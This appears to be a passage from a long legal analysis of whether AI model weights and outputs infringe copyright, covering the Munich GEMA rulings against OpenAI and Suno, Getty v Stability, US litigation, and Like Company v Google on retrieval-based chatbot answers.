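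Taylor Wessing's extracts from the judgment show that the judge accepted memorization as technically possible, particularly for material that appears many times in the training data. Early Stable Diffusion models produced versions of Getty's watermarks because training had fitted the weights too closely to images that carried them. This helped Getty succeed, to a limited extent, on its trade mark claim. But the watermarks were not among the works in the copyright claim, and the judge found "no evidence" that those works had been memorized.

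A&O Shearman reports criticism that the judge misunderstood model weights, because a model that can regurgitate a work is, at least functionally, storing it. This criticism has some force against the judgment's general statements, which describe the weights purely as the product of learned patterns, but less against the result, because Getty had not shown that the model could regurgitate any of the pictures in question.

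The judge acknowledged that a company might avoid UK copyright law by training a model abroad and then importing it. But the 1988 Act protects owners against copies, and the judge thought Parliament had not meant it to cover a model that is not a copy. Getty's appeal on this point had produced no known ruling by December 2026.

### How far the two courts disagree

The legal tests in the Munich and London rulings overlap. Both courts accept that electronic storage in any medium can produce a copy, and both require more than the use of a work in training. Taylor Wessing considers the two approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to the evidence. GEMA showed the court matching outputs for every song. Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, and it neither alleged nor proved that the weights had memorized a particular picture.

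The claimants also made different arguments. GEMA argued that the finished weights contained its members' songs. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because of how Stability had made them, whether or not they contained any pictures. The Munich judges did not endorse Getty's broader theory, and it would probably fail under their reasoning, because they did not consider the use of general patterns from a text to be reproduction.

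The Munich and English rulings may still differ on the law. Under the Munich ruling, a work is in the weights if the model can make it perceptible again, however it does so. The English judge asked whether the model stored or contained a copy, and answered by explaining how the model works. Nobody yet knows how an English court would treat a model that reliably produces a near-exact version of a photograph. It could follow the Munich approach and infer storage from the output, or it could hold that the model generates the photograph anew, in which case the output might infringe even though the weights are not a copy.

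*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, suggests from these cases that courts may be treating the technical form of representation as decisive. That is a fair reading of the English judgment but not of the Munich one, where the judges expressly declined to make their ruling depend on the form.

The English ruling protects developers less than its result suggests, because it covers a model trained abroad that has not been shown to store a work. The High Court has not decided a case in which the claimant has evidence that specific pictures or texts can be extracted from the model.

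### The Advocate General's opinion

The Court of Justice of the EU could eventually settle this question for all member states, but it may not do so in Like Company v Google. Advocate General Szpunar advises the judges to declare the two questions about training inadmissible. One reason is the lack of evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The Court's Spanish-language press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives another reason, which is that training is not an "online use" of a press publication and so is not covered by the press publishers' right. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company told the court at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles, so it could not rely on ordinary copyright either.

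Szpunar's remarks on training, some of them provisional, distinguish "the trained model in itself" from the training process and the stages before it. All three come under a heading which states that the use of protected works for training "involves acts of reproduction". That heading does not decide whether a model's weights are a copy. A developer makes copies when it assembles and processes a corpus, but a lawyer can accept this and still deny that the finished model is another copy, as the English judge did.

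If the Court follows the advice on admissibility, it will leave open whether the weights are a copy. The question could reach the Court again through the German cases. The Munich Regional Court saw no need to refer the Suno case to it, but a higher German court may disagree.

### The position in the United States

American claimants first argued that a model is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, simply because the developer trained it on their material. On that theory, every model would infringe the rights in all the protected works in its training data, even those it had not memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report that courts have generally rejected the theory, including in Andersen v Stability AI in 2023 and in Kadrey v Meta.

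The artists in Andersen amended their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion, the same generator as in the Getty case, contains "compressed copies" of their pictures. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let this claim proceed, holding that the artists could pursue it even if the model contained their works only as mathematical representations. At that stage of a US case, the judge must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true. The order therefore means the theory is legally possible, but the artists still have to prove that the model contains their pictures.

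The US Copyright Office reached a similar conclusion in May 2025, in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It said a model's weights may infringe the reproduction right if the model has retained or memorized a substantial amount of protected expression from a work. The Office's reports can influence judges but do not bind them.

The judge in Kadrey did not take the question further. He considered regurgitation only for its effect on the market for the books, and an expert using prompts designed to make the Llama models regurgitate could not get more than fifty words and punctuation marks from any of them. In the Suno case, the Munich court applied US law to the training. It found infringing copies in Suno's downloads, conversions and back-ups, but left open whether the weights also contained copies.

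More than a hundred US lawsuits now allege that generative AI infringes copyright, but according to Lemley and Cooper, the courts have not yet addressed whether a trained model is itself a copy. In most training cases, the developer concedes that it copied works into its corpus and defends those copies as fair use, so the judge can decide the dispute without examining the model's weights.

The US statute gives judges little guidance. It requires a copy to be a material object, and a server that holds a model is certainly one, but courts have never had to decide whether information is a copy if it might or might not produce the work on a given attempt. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to take a functional approach and find a copy of a particular work only where someone can extract that work in a straightforward way. They call this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying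 policy. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, formerly represented the defendants in Andersen, Kadrey and Bartz, and says the article does not reflect any client's views.

A finding that the weights are a copy would not by itself decide a US case. Cooper and colleagues point out that fair use might protect the model, as it might protect the training dataset, and that courts treat copies used only inside a system differently from those that reach the public. This could put developers of open-weight models at a disadvantage, because they give the alleged copy to everyone who downloads the weights, while a company that offers a chatbot keeps its weights on its own servers. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, though they also doubt that all of them should have blanket protection.

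### Competing tests for a copy

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes the fullest argument for treating memorization as copying. They define a model as having memorized a specific piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. They regard memorization as a property of the weights. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, may make a memorized song appear more or less often, but does not change how much of it is in the model. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* notes that this position moves the copyright question from the output back to the model and does not depend on whether the user meant to extract anything.

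Cooper and Grimmelmann also consider how likely a model must be to output a near-exact copy of a work before the model itself counts as a copy. They argue that the probability has to be high enough to rule out coincidence. Any probability above zero cannot be enough, because a language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. It would then be a copy of every text that anyone could write with its vocabulary, including novels that do not exist yet. They compare a model to a "probabilistic jukebox", which contains its records even though it picks among them at random.

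Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, an essay attacking the OpenAI ruling, distinguishes the ordinary copies a developer makes while preparing a corpus from the saved model, which it describes as a huge matrix of numbers that nobody can open to read a song. The distinction is useful because a finding about the corpus doesn't settle whether the weights are a copy. But the argument about readability would also exclude MP3 files, since nobody can read a song in their numbers either, and both EU and US law accept copies that people can perceive only with a machine.

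*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) makes the more careful objection that existing methods for reconstructing training data do not necessarily reveal whether a copy exists in the model. This objection is strongest when the researcher supplies much of the answer, for example by giving the model a detailed summary of the passage or by combining fragments from many attempts. It is much weaker when a short, open-ended request returns a long passage in order, because the user has supplied almost none of the text. Unless the system looked the passage up, it must have come from the model's weights.

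The paper also reports an objection of principle from the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who argues that the search for a copy inside the model focuses on the physical side of copying. In his view, copyright protects expression, and a physical encoding that serves no expressive purpose falls outside it. Other scholars cited in the paper would exclude machine-learning uses that do not convey the authors' expression to anyone. These arguments fit the large majority of works in a corpus, which leave only general patterns in the model. They are harder to apply to "Atemlos", because ChatGPT gave the lyrics to anyone who asked for the chorus. As an account of existing law, they are also hard to reconcile with the wording of the EU directive, which covers reproduction in any form, regardless of the copy's purpose.

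*Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes a compromise, under which a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. The proposal would cover the nine songs in the OpenAI case, since asking a chatbot for lyrics is normal use, but not text that only a researcher with special software could recover. Its author concedes that the proposal does not solve the whole problem.

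Four examples show that the choice of test changes the result for some works but not others. Three come from the measurements of Llama 3.1 70B and one from the Suno case.

| Test | First Harry Potter book, which the model reproduced almost in full | Suno song that took up to 176 attempts | *The Da Vinci Code* passages with a probability of 10⁻²¹ | Novel published after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
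| Any probability above zero | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |
| Too likely to be coincidence | Copy | Copy | Copy | No copy |
| Straightforward to extract | Copy | Arguable | No copy | No copy |
| Perceptible in normal use | Arguable | Arguable | No copy | No copy |

The Munich court's approach is closest to the second row. It looked for matches that coincidence could not explain and did not require the model to return the song on every attempt. It has not had to rule on anything like the *Da Vinci Code* passages, which no user could expect to see. Under the German definition, a reproduction must be able to make the work perceptible, which such passages can hardly do.

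The tests in the last two rows have the drawback of making the status of the weights depend on the product around them. If a company's filter keeps lyrics out of its chatbot's answers, normal use no longer reveals the songs, and extraction may stop being straightforward, even though the weights haven't changed. If the company later published the weights, or someone stole them, they would then count as a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann's test, in the second row, gives the same answer in both situations, but it can make a company liable for text that its users will never receive.

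Privacy regulators face the same problem. As A&O Shearman notes, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, has said that model weights can be personal data if they retain training data in a form that someone can reproduce. This is close to the Munich court's reasoning about songs. It also suggests that people with no copyright to enforce could raise similar questions with a developer about the same weights.

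## Whether the output is a copy

Generative models often reproduce a work with changes, such as a wrong line in a verse or a few different notes in a tune, and sometimes produce a close match only after many attempts. Courts therefore have to decide how close an output must be to the original to count as a copy, and how much of the match came from the person who wrote the prompt. Both questions matter even if the model's weights are not a copy, because an output can itself infringe.

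### The German test for altered works

The Munich regional court explained its test most fully in the Suno judgment, LG München I (2026). It asks whether a listener can recognise in the output elements of the original that reflect the composer's own free creative choices. The test follows rulings of the Court of Justice of the EU, including one on furniture design from December 2025. A later work can infringe even if it gives a different overall impression, as long as it repeats the details that make the earlier work distinctive. Repeating even a small part is enough if that part expresses the author's creativity by itself.

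Section 23 of the German Copyright Act extends this protection to altered versions, unless they keep a sufficient distance from the original, meaning that its protected elements are no longer recognisable. The judges saw no need to sort outputs into reproductions and adaptations, since an adaptation in material form is also a reproduction. Small errors therefore don't help a developer, because if a chatbot gets one line of a verse wrong, the correct lines can still infringe.

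### The lyrics from ChatGPT

The OpenAI judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), lists the prompts that GEMA's lawyers used. They asked in German for the lyrics of a named song, then who wrote it, and then for the chorus and the first and second verses. In further chats they asked for the guitar chords and, if ChatGPT gave only the chords, for the lyrics as well.

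Some of these chats ran on GPT-4 and others on custom assistants the lawyers had built on GPT-4o. ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers, and the lawyers had switched that function off in the custom assistants, so the lyrics could not have come from a web search. The lawyers had also told the assistants that they were experts on lyrics who knew every song text and could give it correctly and completely. That instruction may have made a full answer more likely than a refusal or a summary, but it contained no lyrics, so the wording had to come from the model.

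*Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), by the Swiss music rights society SUISA, reports that very simple prompts could produce complete lyrics, such as those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The judgment records that the model output the nine texts in altered versions, and GEMA filed a side-by-side comparison with the originals. The court's order forbids OpenAI to output the lyrics in whole, in part or in altered form, so the changes did not protect the company.

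GEMA's copyright claim depended on the words that ChatGPT got right, but GEMA also brought a separate claim over the errors. It argued that by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters, ChatGPT had violated their general right of personality, a German right that protects a person's identity and reputation. The court dismissed this claim, and GEMA had to pay 20% of the costs, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

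### The Suno prompts

In the Suno case, which concerned only the music, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and style without any musical instructions, and repeated the identical prompt up to 176 times:

| Work | Style in the prompt | Identical prompts | True success rates that fit exactly one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 0.014% to 3.1% |
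| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 0.02% to 4.4% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 0.18% to 34% |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 0.21% to 38% |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 0.32% to 53% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | 0.63% to 81% |

The last column is a calculation, not a finding of the court. It gives the 95% confidence interval for the chance that a single prompt succeeds, assuming that exactly one prompt in each series succeeded.

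That assumption may be wrong. Suno makes two recordings for every prompt, so the 338 prompts in the table should have produced 676 recordings. GEMA filed one recording for each work and said it had chosen the most striking example of infringement. It maintained that other recordings in the series also infringed, but did not give them to the court. Although the judges knew how many prompts GEMA had used, they could not tell how many of the resulting recordings infringed.

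Suno accused GEMA of provoking the results with thousands of elaborate prompts. The judges called this simply wrong. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts in total, but only 338 of them concerned the works in the case.

### What one success in 176 attempts shows

The judgment gives the number of prompts that GEMA entered, and the disputed version of "Atemlos" could have been chosen from the results of any of them. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, goes slightly further when it says that producing this version "took 176 identical prompts".

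Suppose that one prompt in 176 succeeds on average. The chance of at least one success in 176 attempts is then

1 − (175/176)¹⁷⁶ ≈ 0.63

A user who enters the prompt 176 times would therefore have a 37% chance of getting nothing. The user would need 526 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

It is even harder to estimate the true rate from a single series. If one prompt in 50 succeeded, the chance of seeing exactly one success in 176 attempts would be about 10%. If one in 1,000 succeeded, it would be about 15%. The result fits both rates about equally well, although one is twenty times the other. The short series are even less informative, since one success in four attempts could come from a song that Suno almost always reproduces or from one that it reproduces less than once in a hundred attempts. The table therefore doesn't show that "Mambo No. 5" was easier to obtain than "Atemlos", as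 GEMA's staff may have stopped sooner.

GEMA could have narrowed the range by filing all the recordings from each series. If listeners had then judged them without knowing which ones GEMA considered infringing, the court would have had a usable estimate of the rate.

The success rate does not affect whether the recording GEMA filed is a copy, since one infringing recording is enough. It does affect how easily the public can get the song and how many users are likely to receive it. The judges considered the likely number of recipients when they assessed the effect on the market under US law. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, and the judges thought that with so many users the effect would be significant even if only one in 176 prompts succeeded.

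### Whether supplying the lyrics made the test unfair

Suno argued that the original lyrics gave its model as much information about the songs as possible, and that the number of syllables and the stresses necessarily determine the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The court rejected this because lyrics do not determine a melody, the same reason it gave in its finding on memorization.

A rough calculation supports the court. Suppose the lyrics fixed the whole rhythm and the style left only three equally likely pitches for each note. A 20-note phrase would still have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible melodies. The chance that any of the 352 recordings from 176 prompts would match a particular melody would be about 1 in 10 million. The true chance is higher because real melodies follow familiar patterns and a near match is enough to infringe, but the disputed recordings matched over much more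 than one phrase.

The lyrics probably made it easier to find the song in the model. Suno itself explained that when its training data contains several versions of a work, the model learns stronger links between the work's title, genre or lyrics and its musical features. If a user then enters details that are rare in the training data, the output tends to have similar features. The judges also cited *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, who replaced lyrics with nonsense that had the same sounds, rhymes and cadence. Suno's model was particularly good at producing music very close to the original from such prompts.

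This evidence partly supports both sides. Suno is right that the pattern of syllables influences the result, but the pattern leads to one particular tune only because the model learned to connect the two in training. Nobody would expect a composer who had never heard "Atemlos" to write the same melody from its lyrics. GEMA's claim also excluded the lyrics, so the words it supplied did not count towards the match.

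Suno has a stronger objection if the question is what ordinary users receive. It said people do not normally enter the lyrics of existing songs, and its terms of use prohibit it. GEMA answered that forum and social media posts show many users doing so. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), the judges pointed to YouTube tutorials on making covers of well-known songs with Suno. The tutorials show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Suno also said it had introduced a filter that blocks protected lyrics in prompts, but GEMA said no such filter was working when it sued. Even a working filter might miss the sound-alike lyrics from *Bob's Confetti* if it looked only for the exact words.

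In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects an appeal to focus on the finding that the prompts were simple and open-ended. That finding also helped the court hold Suno, rather than the people who entered the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

### The judges' musical comparison

The judges played the six originals and the six outputs aloud at the hearing on 9 March 2026. They first decided which elements of each song were creative enough for protection, then looked for those elements in the output. Suno wanted a court-appointed expert for both steps, and the judges refused. Under German case law, people who are reasonably familiar with music decide whether a song deserves protection, and the average listener decides whether it is recognisable. The judges considered themselves part of both groups. They accepted that a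 court may need an expert for material such as a very short sequence of notes, but this case involved whole songs or a whole chorus.

Both sides had filed expert reports, and the judges compared the scores section by section rather than relying on listening alone. They mainly used the transcriptions in one of GEMA's reports. The outputs contained the original lyrics, and a listener who hears the words of "Atemlos" will think of that song whatever the tune, so listening could overstate the musical similarity. Comparing the notes avoids this problem, as would playing the melodies without the words.

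The output matched much of "Atemlos". It had the same key and tempo, although the prompt had specified neither, and the same four sections in the same order. The verse kept the rhythm but changed some notes, and the chorus melody was nearly identical. Both versions end the chorus phrases on a minor chord, where listeners to this kind of pop would expect a major one. The output lacked the original's introduction and short ending, and one rising figure came a bar and a half early. The judges considered these differences too small to matter.

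"Rasputin" shows why the judges had to identify the protected elements first. Part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, which anyone may use. If the output had repeated only that part, the match would have done little to show that it copied protected elements. The judges found that the songwriters' creativity lay mainly in combining the folk-like verse with a new chorus that changes from minor to major, and the output reproduced this combination.

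The comparison for "Daddy Cool" is easier to challenge. The output simplified the bass line, changed some chords, replaced the guitar with a keyboard and added handclaps. The string parts did not match but played a similar role. The judges relied on the vocal melody, which they found almost unchanged, and on the way the chorus answers the verse. Suno's expert had seen only very slight creativity in the vocals. An exchange between voices is a common technique that no composer owns, so the finding depends on how closely the output followed this song's version of it. The judges expressed no doubt about the other five works but discussed "Daddy Cool" separately.

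### On-demand access and communication to the public

GEMA lost one of its claims, that Suno had made the songs available to the public under section 19a of the German Copyright Act. That section requires that people can access a work at a place and time of their choice. The court held that users who may need to enter the same prompt up to 176 times cannot get a song when they choose. GEMA had the burden of proving easier access, and it had not filed the recordings that might have proved it.

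Suno's free plan allows ten songs a day. If both recordings from a prompt count towards the limit, a free user can enter five prompts a day and would need 36 days to enter 176. The $10 monthly plan allows 500 songs, enough for 250 prompts.

The court then upheld GEMA's alternative claim, based on the general right of communication to the public in section 15(2). The German statute lists several forms of this right, including on-demand access, but courts can recognise others where EU law requires them. The broader right does not require that members of the public can choose when to access a work. A radio station, for example, communicates a song to the public even though its listeners cannot decide when it plays.

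PPC Land reports that the court found Suno itself communicates the songs to the public by providing the model. The court considered the audience large enough to be a public because the service is open to anyone with an internet connection and has more than a million paying subscribers. It considered that public new because training turned the songs into memorized works and Suno offers them through a different technical process from the original publication.

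One weakness of the comparison with radio is that everyone who listens to a station receives the same song, whereas each Suno recording goes to one user unless that user publishes it. Suno argued that its outputs could not reach a public because the same prompt does not reliably produce the same result. The court's answer depends on treating everyone who can use the generator as the public, not just the people who receive a particular recording. The court applied this reasoning to offering the model as well as to the outputs, which Morrison Foerster calls "particularly far-reaching". On this view, a developer can infringe by offering a model that has memorized a song even if users rarely get the song from it.

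The judgment rejects the claim that the songs were made available to the public, although some early summaries, including one by the law firm CMS, describe them that way. In the OpenAI case, where a user only had to ask for the text of a song, the court's order covers both making the lyrics available and reproducing them. The difference has little effect on the outcome for Suno, which lost under the broader right. It would matter more if a higher court rejected the finding under that right, because GEMA would then be left with its reproduction claims.

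### Substantial similarity in the United States

Under US law, a claimant must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected expression. Someone who independently writes the same words does not infringe. Developers who trained a model on the work will find it hard to argue that a long match arose independently, so disputes over outputs tend to be about substantial similarity.

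Courts in New York ask whether an ordinary observer would regard the protected parts of the two works as essentially the same. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, they use a "more discerning" observer, who disregards facts, general ideas and stock scenes. They also consider a work's total concept and feel. The Munich court instead looks for recognisable creative details, even if the overall impressions differ. The tests often lead to the same result, since a work that repeats enough distinctive details usually has a similar feel.

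On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein applied the US test to outputs that did not repeat an author's sentences. Authors in the New York litigation had complained about ChatGPT's summaries of their books and its outlines for new sequels, and OpenAI had asked Stein to dismiss the claim. He examined outputs based on George R. R. Martin's novels, including a summary of *A Game of Thrones* that retold the plot with its characters, settings and themes. He held that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar to the originals. Stein let the claim proceed without finding infringement and left fair use for later.

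Earlier law gives the authors some support. In 1993 the federal appeals court in New York held that a book infringed copyright by retelling episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* at length and in detail. But ChatGPT condensed a novel of about 300,000 words into a few hundred, as encyclopedias and reviews do. If such a short summary is substantially similar to the novel, many ordinary summaries are too, and their writers have to rely on fair use.

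The ruling also separates infringement from memorization, since extraction tests do not detect a summary written in new words. A good summary does not prove that the model memorized the novel either, because the model could have learned the plot from reviews and fan sites. Learning it that way might not help OpenAI under US law, because a person can copy protected expression indirectly, through someone else's copy. The claim therefore covers outputs that a developer could not prevent just by removing duplicate books from its training data.

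### The New York Times exhibits

With its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI, the New York Times filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles, largely word for word. OpenAI objected mainly to how the newspaper had obtained them. In January 2024 it said publicly that the Times had manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts of the articles. In a court filing the next month, it added that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug. The Times replied that it had entered only the first few words or sentences of its articles.

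If a prompt contains part of an article, that part should not count as output, so only the text after it can show copying. This made the Times's task harder than that of GEMA, which supplied lyrics but claimed only the music. But a long continuation that is not in the prompt must have another source. The Times's method resembles the standard extraction test.

The number of attempts does not explain the matches either. If the Times had made 20,000 attempts, for example, spread evenly over the 100 articles, each article would have had 200, not many more than "Atemlos" had. A long passage is so unlikely to match by chance that even tens of thousands of attempts would still be very unlikely to produce a match.

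OpenAI's objection is stronger on the question of how often readers would see such text. Few people who already have an article need a chatbot to continue it, but a reader stopped by a paywall may have just the first few sentences, which is what the Times entered. The complaint also includes a chat in which the user said a paywall was blocking the article "Snow Fall" and asked for its first paragraph, which ChatGPT supplied. One chat doesn't show how common such requests are, but this user got the text without entering an excerpt or an elaborate prompt.

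### Pictures of protected characters

An image can infringe copyright without matching any earlier image. US copyright can protect a character separately from the films or drawings in which it appears. In a 2015 case about the Batmobile, the federal appeals court for California held that such a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over outputs showing characters such as Darth Vader, Shrek and the Minions.

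Under this test, a new image of Darth Vader on a beach can infringe even if no such scene exists in any film. Researchers who study memorization in image models usually apply a narrower test. As LG München I notes in the Suno judgment, they count an output as memorized if its pixels differ very little from those of a training image. An image generator could therefore produce no memorized images by that measure and still produce infringing pictures of a character. The prompt also contributes less than it did in the Suno case, where GEMA entered complete lyrics, because a user who types "Darth Vader" gives the model only a name and no description of the helmet, mask or cape.

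## When the answer is written from pages fetched live

Extraction research is mostly irrelevant to answers that a chatbot writes from fetched web pages, because the model doesn't need to have memorized those pages. Courts have to look at the copies the system makes while producing an answer and at how closely the answer follows the page.

### The retrieval process, step by step

Systems for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) differ in detail, but most go through these stages:

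| Stage | What happens | Where a copy may arise |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing, before anyone asks | A program called a crawler visits websites and saves the text of their pages | In the index, for as long as the company keeps the page |
| Query | Software turns the user's question into search terms | Nowhere, unless the user has pasted in an article |
| Search | Software ranks pages, or passages from them, by how well they fit the query | Usually nowhere new, since it works on the index |
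| Fetch | The system takes the text from the index or downloads the page again | In the server's memory |
| Prompt | Software places the best passages in the model's input, with the question and instructions | In the input, at least until the answer is complete |
| Answer | The model writes its reply token by token | In the reply, and in any saved chat history |

The fetched text changes the probability of each token in the answer. Without it, the model computes p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where q is the question and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer so far. With it, the model computes p(yₜ | q, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where d is the text of the page. Language models are good at repeating text from their input. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5 without the page and 0.98 with it, its chance of producing the passage rises from about one in a quadrillion to 36%.

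Asking the same question with web search on and then off is a simple way to test where a passage came from. GEMA's lawyers switched search off to show that ChatGPT had memorized their songs. A publisher who wants to prove retrieval can look for text that appears only when search is on.

Copies that users never receive may also infringe copyright. The EU's InfoSoc Directive covers temporary copies but exempts some. An exempt copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, and have no economic significance of its own. Its only purpose must be to enable a lawful use or an intermediary's transmission between third parties. Text held in memory for a few seconds fits these conditions better than an index that keeps whole articles for weeks.

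US law differs in requiring a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration". In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that a cable company's buffers, which stored each piece of a programme for no more than 1.2 seconds, did not meet this requirement. A chatbot usually takes longer than that to write an answer, and it may keep the fetched text for follow-up questions.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

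Like Company v Google is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the EU. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals, and its advertising revenue depends on how many people visit them. On 21 July 2023 one of its sites, balatonkornyeke.hu, reported that the singer Kozsó still hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. The article was free to read.

A user later asked Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the site's article about the plan. According to Rijo, the answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also mentioned critics who worried about the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

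Like Company said the answer showed that Gemini had accessed the article, and that Google had infringed its press publishers' right continuously from June 2023 to May 2024. The right does not cover "individual words or very short extracts", but the company argued that Google had used more than that. Google replied that the answer contained only some facts from the article and that most of it was hallucination, meaning that the model had made it up. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out these arguments and the four questions that the Hungarian court referred:

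1. Does a chatbot communicate a press publication to the public if its answer displays text partly identical to the publisher's pages, and long enough for protection? If so, does it matter that the chatbot merely predicts the next word?
2. Is training a language model an act of reproduction?
3. If it is, does the exception for text and data mining (TDM) cover it?
4. If a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of a press publication, and the answer displays some or all of that publication, does the chatbot's provider reproduce it?

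Questions 1 and 4 assume that the chatbot displayed text from the publication, which makes the dolphin answer an awkward example.

### Why retrieval is the likelier explanation

Szpunar presumed that Gemini had used Like Company's articles to answer queries, but saw nothing to suggest that Google had trained its models on them. Google had told the Hungarian court that Gemini collects data from the Google Search database. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* relies on that statement to conclude that a model whose training was complete almost certainly worked from the website's live content. The user had also named the website and the subject of the article, which is enough for a search engine to find it.

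A local story about dolphins is also unlikely to have appeared often enough in the training data for a model to memorize it. If Google had trained the model before 21 July 2023, the model could not have memorized the article.

At the March 2026 hearing, one of the judges pressed Google on whether it acknowledged a risk of memorization. Hong reports in Courthouse News that Google's lawyer could not completely rule out the risk but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

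However, the answer itself is weak evidence of retrieval. The user's request already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so a model with no access to the article could have written a plausible story around them. Such a model would be expected to invent details, although models sometimes do so even when they have the right page. Google's logs could show whether the system had fetched the article.

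### When an answer infringes

Szpunar treats RAG as an online use of a press publication, so the press publishers' right applies. But the right protects only the article's form of expression, not the facts it reports. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he reasons that the right exists to protect publishers' investment and not to give them a monopoly on news. On his test, a chatbot's use of an article falls under the reproduction right in either of two situations:

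- The chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

The same circumstances affect the copies in the server's memory, which Szpunar considers legally relevant in some cases and freely permitted in others.

Applied to the dolphin article, the test would give roughly these results:

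| Answer | Likely result |
|---|---|
| States in new words that Kozsó wants to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake | Free, because these are facts |
| Repeats most of the article's sentences | Infringes |
| Rewords each sentence but keeps the article's recognisable way of telling the story | Can infringe, because paraphrase alone is no defence |
| Describes an invented pool | Free, because the article contains no such text |
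| States one fact, after the system got round a paywall to read the article | Can infringe because of the access |

Many people want only the facts of a news story, so a two-sentence summary in new words can replace the article for them. Szpunar's test does not restrict such a summary, because the test also requires recognisable reuse of the article's expression.

This limits how much the test can help publishers. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that publishers' traffic has dwindled as AI summaries replace search results that link to other sites. If those summaries repeat only facts, publishers could win this legal argument and still lose most of the same visitors.

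Under Szpunar's separate test for making a publication available to the public, the article's expression must, as a rule, be systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it, so one close match would not normally be enough. RAG may make this pattern easier to prove than memorization does, because the system can put the same page in the prompt whenever someone asks about the story. In the Suno case, by contrast, GEMA lost its claim about on-demand access because a user might have needed 176 attempts to get a song.

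Google also argued that its answers did not reach a new public because everyone on the internet could already read the articles, but Szpunar's test has no general exemption for freely accessible pages.

### Paywalls, crawlers and consent

If a chatbot bypasses a publisher's paywall, the publisher does not have to show that the answer copied any wording. Like Company, a publisher, had no paywall, so on the known facts it must rely on similarity between its articles and the answers.

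Google argued that a publisher that leaves articles open to everyone implicitly consents to their use by chatbots. Szpunar rejected this. Publishers can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. But Google uses the same crawlers for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may damage its position in search results. A publisher that leaves its site open may therefore only want people to find it. In Hungary, Like Company similarly argued that agreeing to appear in a search engine did not mean agreeing to any further use.

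It is less clear whether robots.txt counts as an effective technical barrier. A paywall withholds the text, while robots.txt only makes a request that a crawler can ignore. In December 2025 Judge Stein in New York held that robots.txt does not control access under the US ban on circumventing technical protection. If the Court of Justice took the same view of EU law, a publisher that relied on robots.txt alone would still have to prove that the answer copied its expression.

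### Like Company's own claim

Szpunar's guidance to the Hungarian court is unfavourable to Like Company. Rijo notes that the dolphin answer does not appear to meet Szpunar's test, and the answer's most specific details were not in the article. Szpunar also thinks Google seems to have taken appropriate measures against infringing answers, which matters for its responsibility as a provider. Like Company alleges infringement over nearly a year, so it could still win if other answers from that period match its articles more closely.

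The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the case or set a date for its decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the judges often follow an Advocate General's opinion.

### Objections to the reference and the opinion

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, urged the Court to be cautious because the Hungarian reference is "factually murky". It said the reference confuses chatbots, language models and search engines, and mixes questions about training with questions about answers.

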